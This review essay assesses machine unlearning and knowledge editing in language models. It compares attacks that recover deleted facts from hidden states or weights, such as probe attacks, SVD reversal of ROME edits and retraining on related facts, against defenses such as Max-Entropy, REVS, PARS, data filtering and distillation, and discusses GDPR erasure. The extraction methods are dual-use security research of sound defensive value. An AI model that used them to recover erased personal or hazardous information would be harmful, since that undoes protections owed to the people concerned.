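The paper's appendix weakens the claim that the Probability Delta attack was unforeseen. On GPT-J, the defenses cover layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28, which include every layer selected for that attack (8, 9 and 16 to 23). The Head Projection attack does not use layers 8 and 9. Probability Delta differed from what the defenses covered only in how it picks tokens from the layers.

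The test on Llama-2 is closer to fair, because the attack uses layers 21 to 30 and the defense starts at layer 23. The table gives the Probability Delta attack's success on Llama-2 and in the other settings.

| Model, editing method and dataset | Fact Erasure | Head Projection defense | Max-Entropy defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 25.4 | 20.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 43.8 | 56.8 | 2.4 |
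| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 46.2 | 38.3 | 39.0 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 42.1 | 72.5 | 38.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 41.7 | 41.3 | 61.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 26.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Max-Entropy does well on Llama-2 despite the two undefended layers, which slightly supports the claim. But defending all the attacked layers is clearly not enough. The defense again covers them all on GPT-2 XL, yet Max-Entropy is no better than Fact Erasure when used with ROME and much worse when used with MEMIT.

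Max-Entropy also fails with MEMIT on GPT-J. Head Projection, the attack Max-Entropy was designed for, recovered 34% of the CounterFact facts. MEMIT only approximates the value that the search finds, and the approximation may not preserve an objective that has to hold at 15 layers. The success with ROME on GPT-J is weak evidence of how well the same objective will work with another model or editing method.

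### Pushing a secret down the ranking

CounterFact's capitals and countries are harmless, and each answer is one token long. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) tested deletion on personal data. They found 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorized, and trained the model to memorize made-up social security numbers. For each secret, they deleted only the two rarest tokens, since an attacker needs the whole sequence.

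REVS edits columns of the second MLP matrix, the same W that ROME edits. The MLP adds each column to the hidden state, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. REVS selects columns that the prompt activates strongly and that favor the secret token. It converts each selected column n into a list of token scores, v = Un, where U is the model's output matrix. It then lowers the secret token's score and converts the list back with U†, the pseudoinverse of U. Because U has no exact inverse, this conversion is approximate, so REVS repeats the step until the token's rank has dropped far enough. For Llama-3-8B, the target rank was around 105,000 in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

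Ashuach and colleagues compared this with the Head Projection and Max-Entropy defenses. In the table below, the first number in each cell is resistance to a logit lens attack on every layer. A score of 100 means that, in each layer, at least one of the secret's two tokens was outside the top 100. The second number is the percentage of other memorized secrets the model could still reproduce, which measures the deletion's precision.

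| Secrets in Llama-3-8B | REVS | Max-Entropy | Head Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 98.9 / 82.2 | 5.2 / 1.4 | 3.1 / 4.2 |
| Email addresses | 59.7 / 65.7 | 69.8 / 20.2 | 64.3 / 20.4 |
| Web addresses | 78.2 / 30.9 | 32.9 / 8.1 | 26.3 / 7.3 |

The older defenses hid email addresses slightly better than REVS, but they also erased about four fifths of the addresses that were supposed to stay. Ashuach and colleagues deleted 50 to 100 secrets before testing, which is harder than deleting one fact at a time, as Patil and colleagues did, so the results don't show that the older defenses fail on single secrets. The ranking also depends on the model. In GPT-J, Head Projection protected email addresses about as well as REVS (resistance scores of 82.6 and 81.1) and kept more of the other addresses, while Max-Entropy scored only 35.0.

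REVS lowers tokens in the ranking that the output matrix produces, and its tests are also limited because the attacks search that same ranking. The results for one attack, a version of Probability Delta, are almost uninformative because the unedited model already scored above 90 for resistance to it. Ashuach and colleagues list tests with trained probes as future work.

### The ranking reverses on a multimodal model

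In UnLOK-VQA, Patil and colleagues tried all six objectives on LLaVA, and this time the Head Projection defense worked best. The Head Projection attack recovered 30.0% of the answers after Fact Erasure, 18.5% after Max-Entropy and 3.6% after the Head Projection defense. Error Injection leaked 42% to 48% of the answers in the whitebox tests without further training, far below the 99% on GPT-J.

The Head Projection defense also helped against blackbox attacks, which neither whitebox defense had done on GPT-J. It cut the success rate from 45.5% to 15.7% for the attack that changes both the question and the image, whereas Max-Entropy left it at 43.1%. The location of the edit also mattered. When Patil and colleagues edited the component that passes image information to the language model, rather than the language model's own layers, the same attack succeeded 57.3% of the time despite the defense.

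They suggest that an answer is easier to hide when the model is uncertain about it, and that the older objectives may push its probability so low that it becomes conspicuous. This fits the poor results for the older objectives but fits less well with the ranking of the two new ones, since Max-Entropy aims directly at uncertainty and came second. The version of LLaVA with 13 billion weights leaked less than the 7-billion one after Fact Erasure, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence that scale makes deletion safer.

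### Training against a learned probe

Under all of these defenses, a hidden state might still contain the answer in a form that the model's output matrix doesn't decode. Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such information with generative probes, which are logit lenses with a matrix fitted to the attack. For each layer, they trained a copy of the output matrix to produce the deleted answers from that layer's hidden states, using 80% of the questions for training and the other 20% for testing.

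On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, the probes recovered more from the hidden states than appeared in the models' outputs for almost every unlearning method. RMU, which unlearns by pushing hidden states away from their usual values, had done well against simpler probes that only choose among multiple-choice answers, but the generative probes still extracted a lot from it.

But a probe with this many parameters could learn some things on its own. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so the training questions may reveal part of the answer to a test question. Separating what the probe learned from what the model had kept would require training the same probe on a model that never saw those authors.

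Reisizadeh and colleagues also proposed PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), which uses such probes during unlearning. It minimizes

L_f(θ) + α L_r(θ) − (β/|L_p|) L_p(θ, φ*(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and φ* for the best probes that training can find for those weights. L_f is the NPO loss on the unwanted answers, and L_r is the loss on material the model should keep. L_p is the probes' prediction error on the unwanted material, summed over the |L_p| chosen layers. It has a minus sign, so PARS rewards changes that make even the best probes fail. The constants α and β set how much each part counts. Unlike Max-Entropy, which hides the answer from one fixed lens, PARS has to hide it from probes that adapt to the model's weights.

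When asked the year of Elton John's stag party, the NPO version of Llama 2 answered 2004, but a probe of its hidden states still gave 2005. After PARS, the model answered 2012 and the probe gave "2 Silicon Valley techies."

The overall results are more modest. On TOFU, PARS had a leak@64 of 73.7, against 75.9 for NPO and 84.3 before unlearning, so 64 attempts at each question still produced most of the answers. The paper's tables don't support its introduction's claims of an 82.7% reduction in this leakage and "perfect" forgetting by another measure. Some of the remaining leakage must be guessing, as it was for the control model in the earlier Leak@k tests. But RULE, which trains on sampled answers, leaked almost nothing in those tests, so it looks like a much better defense than PARS against an attacker who can only send prompts.

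PARS also scored −104.6 on a test that estimates from token probabilities whether a text was in the training data. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower scores as better, and every other model scored between −1.8 and −6.3. A score this extreme could help an attacker identify the texts that the developer tried to remove.

The best evidence for PARS comes from the BBC news articles. After a little retraining on some of the deleted material, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reproducing articles word for word, against 41.3 for the best-known method designed to resist such retraining. On TOFU, PARS and NPO had identical scores after the same kind of retraining.

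## What this means for unlearning as a safety tool

Patil and colleagues conclude that editing the weights is the most promising way to delete sensitive information, ahead of changing the training data or training the model to refuse. They also call deletion "a tractable but difficult problem". Their attacks on ROME and MEMIT are good evidence that it is difficult. The evidence that it is tractable is weaker, resting mainly on the Max-Entropy defense, which worked against the whitebox attacks on ROME edits to two models but didn't help against rephrased prompts.

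Whether an imperfect deletion is good enough depends on what attackers can do with the model and on what the developer has promised.

### Public weights and private ones

A company that offers a model only through an interface can limit sampling, filter questions and answers, ban users, and replace the model when someone finds a leak. To claim that users can't get a home address out of the model, the company needs evidence that repeated and rephrased questions fail with those controls in place. It needs to show that the address is absent from the weights only if it also fears that someone will steal them.

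Publishing the weights removes all of these controls, and the developer can't recall the copies. A claim that a fact has been deleted then has to hold against any attack on the weights, including ones not yet invented. If the unedited version is already public, deleting the fact from a new version protects only against people who don't have the old one.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey work up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and match each threat to the depth of removal it requires. They think a model only needs to stop reproducing copyrighted text, but that personal data must also fade from its hidden states. For hazardous knowledge they want "true forgetting", meaning a model equivalent to one retrained without the material, and they find that no family of methods achieves this. Their standard for personal data assumes an attacker without full access to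 the model, so it seems too lenient for models whose weights are public.

### Undoing an edit

ROME adds one matrix to another, so subtracting the added matrix would restore the original model exactly. An attacker who has only the edited weights doesn't know what to subtract but may be able to estimate it. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, did this with singular value decomposition, which writes the edited matrix W′ as a sum of simple pieces:

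W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a column u times a row vᵀ, scaled by its strength σ, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. ROME's update is also a column times a row, and it has to be strong to override the old answer, so it should appear among the first few pieces. In GPT2-XL, the first piece was almost parallel to the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama-3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread over several pieces.

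Youssef and colleagues removed the k strongest pieces and kept the rest. Each matrix has more than a thousand pieces, so removing 15 does little other harm. Llama-3-8B did as well on six standard language tests after the reversal as before it. The table shows results as percentages for 310 ROME edits per model.

| Model | Original output restored, k = 1 | Original output restored, best k | Edited answer remains at best k |
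|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 94.5 (k = 11) | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 (k = 14) | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 80.0 (k = 15) | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 (k = 13) | 26.1 |

The attacker doesn't need the old weights or the prompt used to make the edit. They do need to know which matrix to repair, but edited matrices behave differently from untouched ones. As k went from 0 to 15, GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different outputs on unrelated text with an edited matrix, and 1.37 with an untouched one.

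These percentages overstate how many secrets would come back, because an output counts as restored if its next token matches the original model's, even if that token reveals nothing. For the prompt "Huw Edwards, who works for", GPT-J originally continued with "the BBC", so a match on "the" would count. Other original outputs contained no fact.

An attacker who also has the old weights can recover some of the original answers. Sun and colleagues identified the edited subjects from the difference between the two versions, looked for the prompt on which the model's confidence had risen most after each edit, and gave that prompt to the old model. With 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, this produced the original answer on the first try for 32% of the CounterFact edits and within 20 tries for 74%. On zsRE, the figures were 7% and 42%.

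They also propose a defense that mixes the keys of unrelated subjects into the update while keeping its effect on the real ones. This only partly hides which subjects were edited. Without the defense, the true subjects had an average rank of 50.8 among about 2,000 candidates, where a perfect attack on 100 subjects would give 50.5. With the strongest setting that left MEMIT's edits intact, the average rank was 394. Random guessing would give about 1,000, so an attacker could still narrow the list considerably.

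Both studies used edits that insert a new answer, such as a false employer, so applying their results to deletion is an inference, and it is safer for some results than for others. The row in ROME's update depends on the subject's key, not on the objective, so a deletion should reveal its subject just as an insertion does. Reversal would probably work on Empty Response, because making the model say "dummy" is a kind of insertion. Max-Entropy may be different because it makes the model less confident. An attacker would have to look for prompts on which the model had lost confidence, and the updates may be too weak to stand out among the other pieces.

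### Bringing back some facts by training on others

If someone trains an unlearned model on the deleted facts and the facts return, the model may only have learned them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by unlearning two groups of facts, T and V, then training the model on T and testing it on V. They choose facts that are independent of each other. For example, knowing the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain doesn't help a model work out when Pac-Man came out. If accuracy on V goes up, the model must have kept those facts.

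The ideal behind the test is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, even someone with unlimited skill who studies the weights can only guess whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Retraining on T can show that a method falls short of this ideal but can't show that it succeeds, because a different attack might still work.

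Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, at strengths that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They then trained both the unlearned model and the original on the 628 facts in T and tested them on the 157 in V. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V divided by the original's. For facts learned in pretraining, including dates, academic knowledge and hazardous-knowledge questions, it was at least 88% for every method. Guessing accounts for some of this, since the questions had four options. But if the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

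Their fourth dataset paired random names with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model. In an early version, they could recover these facts too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. On the corrected dataset, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, but still high for RMU. A model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of at least 25%, so those two methods seem to have removed nearly everything.

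This exception matters for other benchmarks such as TOFU, which Reisizadeh and colleagues used to test RULE and PARS, because TOFU also consists of invented facts that a model learns in a short extra round of training. If such facts are easier to remove than facts from pretraining, good results on TOFU are weaker evidence that a method can remove a real person's address. The evidence that they are easier to remove comes from a single dataset. In a separate test on invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger stored the facts in the first half of the network and unlearned them by changing only the second half. Retraining then raised accuracy from 35% to 83%, so the attack can work on invented facts when they are still in the weights.

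This test requires other deleted facts to train on, so nobody can run it on a single ROME edit. But if a developer used MEMIT to process a thousand deletion requests, an attacker who knew a few of the deleted facts could train on them and try to recover the rest.

### Hazardous knowledge is more than a list of facts

WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions before and after unlearning with a relative of RMU. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 54.4% to 25.6% and Mistral-7B's from 55.7% to 25.5%, both close to what guessing would produce. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Zephyr lost 2.5 points and Mistral lost 6.

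These scores measure only what the models answer. RMU also lowered scores on WMDP questions in Deeb and Roger's experiments, but retraining restored most of the accuracy. Unlearning can also change behavior in ways that a developer who checks only WMDP and MMLU would miss. Dang and colleagues deliberately made Zephyr more positive by altering the method's target, and the model's accuracy on negative film reviews dropped from 82.5% to 43.9%.

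Deleting a home address means removing one association, and nobody can work out the address from general knowledge. The ability to plan cyberattacks draws on many facts and skills, most of which have legitimate uses. When ROME changes the answer to a neighboring question, that counts as damage, but someone removing a capability wants the change to spread to questions beyond the training examples without affecting ordinary biology or programming. That boundary is hard to define and even harder to test. Deeb and Roger's method doesn't apply here, because practicing some coding problems teaches a model to solve others.

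Partial removal may still be more useful for a capability than for a private fact. Leaking an address once does all the harm, while a long and difficult task can fail because a few steps are missing. This advantage depends on the removed knowledge staying removed, though, and the retraining results suggest that an attacker who restores some of it may recover much of the rest.

### Other ways to keep a model from knowing

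The case for editing rests partly on the weaknesses of the alternatives, and some of those alternatives have improved since 2023. Patil and colleagues objected that filtering the training data is difficult and expensive, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did it for weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. One version of the filter sent some flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the strictest version removed about 8% of the documents.

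The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than any editing method has. O'Brien and colleagues also saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, even the unfiltered model got only about half of WMDP's biology questions right, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering works on a model that could infer more of what is missing. The filtered models could also use hazardous information provided in the prompt.

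Filtering training data works better for removing topics than for removing one person's information. A topic filter can still work if it throws out some harmless documents and misses a few harmful ones, but a filter for one person's address has to find every copy. Filtering also can't help if the person asks for deletion after training has finished, so the objection from 2023 still holds in that case.

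Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that knew English and Korean to imitate one that had seen only English, until their outputs were almost identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A fresh network trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the information is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge is gone, because the starting weights also matter.

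In practice there is no ideal model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The fresh student was again much harder to retrain than its teacher. To save computation, they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting over:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed denotes the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. The weights don't change when α = 0, and α = β = 1 gives a new random network. Distillation then repairs the damage. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

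That is still a lot of computation for one address, although a developer could collect requests and process them whenever it distills a smaller model anyway. The language experiments used models with 100 million weights, and the researchers tested removing capabilities, not private facts. A student also learns from its teacher's probabilities, so if the teacher still gives the secret a 2% chance, the student may too.

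Refusal training and output filters take less work than unlearning and are quicker to change, but they protect a model only if its weights stay private. They are also less suited to some secrets. To block a particular address, for example, a filter has to store the address or something derived from it, so the company keeps a record of what it promised to delete. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, suggest using the model's hidden states to decide when it should decline to answer. Their risk score is based on traces that unlearning left behind, so it works only if the deletion was incomplete.

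### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. It doesn't define erasure for a neural network. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, addressed a related question in its Opinion 28/2024. The opinion covers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, so that the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself.

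The Board rejected the view that such models are always anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case, and can even order a developer that processed data unlawfully to erase the model. The opinion also mentions unlearning as a possible response when people complain that a model repeats their data.

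This standard is close to Patil, Hase and Bansal's definition of deletion, because it depends on what an attacker could extract and covers both the weights and the outputs. It sets no numerical limit, but the risk from their attacks would be hard to call insignificant. Even after the Max-Entropy defense, rephrased prompts recovered 28% of the facts. The opinion doesn't settle what a developer must do about one person's request when its model is not anonymous.

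An authority would need some way to check a developer's claim. Goel and colleagues propose comparing the hidden states before and after unlearning. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the material to be forgotten, and let B and U be the hidden states of the original and unlearned models. They split what B reveals about Y into two parts:

I(Y; B) = I_unique + I_shared

I_unique is the information found only in the original model, which unlearning has removed. I_shared is the information that is still present in the unlearned model, U. All the major unlearning methods tested left some of this information behind, and models that retained more of it were more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data.

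In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether a probe could recognize memorized passages it had not been trained on. In a small test model, the probe still separated memorized text from paraphrases perfectly after five unlearning methods and after weight editing.

Both audits show that the hidden states differ for material the model once learned, but not that anyone could read the secret. Some of that difference may come from the texts themselves. When Rupa and Andy ran their test on a network with random weights, which can't have memorized anything, they still measured more than half the signal they got from the trained one. They also warn that probe accuracy far below 50%, which some of their own interventions produced, can be mistaken for successful erasure. If a probe is wrong 95% of the time on a two-way question, an attacker can reverse its answers and be right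 95% of the time.

### Imperfect deletion as one layer

Most people who might see a private address in a model's output are asking ordinary questions, not attacking the model. A deletion that works for ordinary questions hides the address from them and also makes an attacker's job harder. Even Deeb and Roger, who argue for testing whether information is really gone, accept that safety may only require making it hard enough to reach.

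When a model is available only through an interface, an attacker has to get past the refusals, the output filter and the deletion. Suppose 5% of attempts get past the refusals and the deleted answer is still available 28% of the time. If the two were independent, 1.4% of attempts would get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because the same rewording can defeat both, but the deletion would still help if it stopped some of the attempts that get past the refusals.

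The main danger is that a developer treats deletion as a substitute for other protections. If its model scores 25% on WMDP, a company might publish weights that it would otherwise have kept private. It would then lose its filters and monitoring and depend on deletion alone, which retraining can undo. Weight editing is therefore easiest to justify as an extra precaution for models that users can reach only through an interface, although Patil and colleagues wanted it partly for models with public weights.

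Developers can also combine some defenses in public models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's hidden states on harmful material. This made the models less able to use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone doesn't prevent. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then gave it the missing information.
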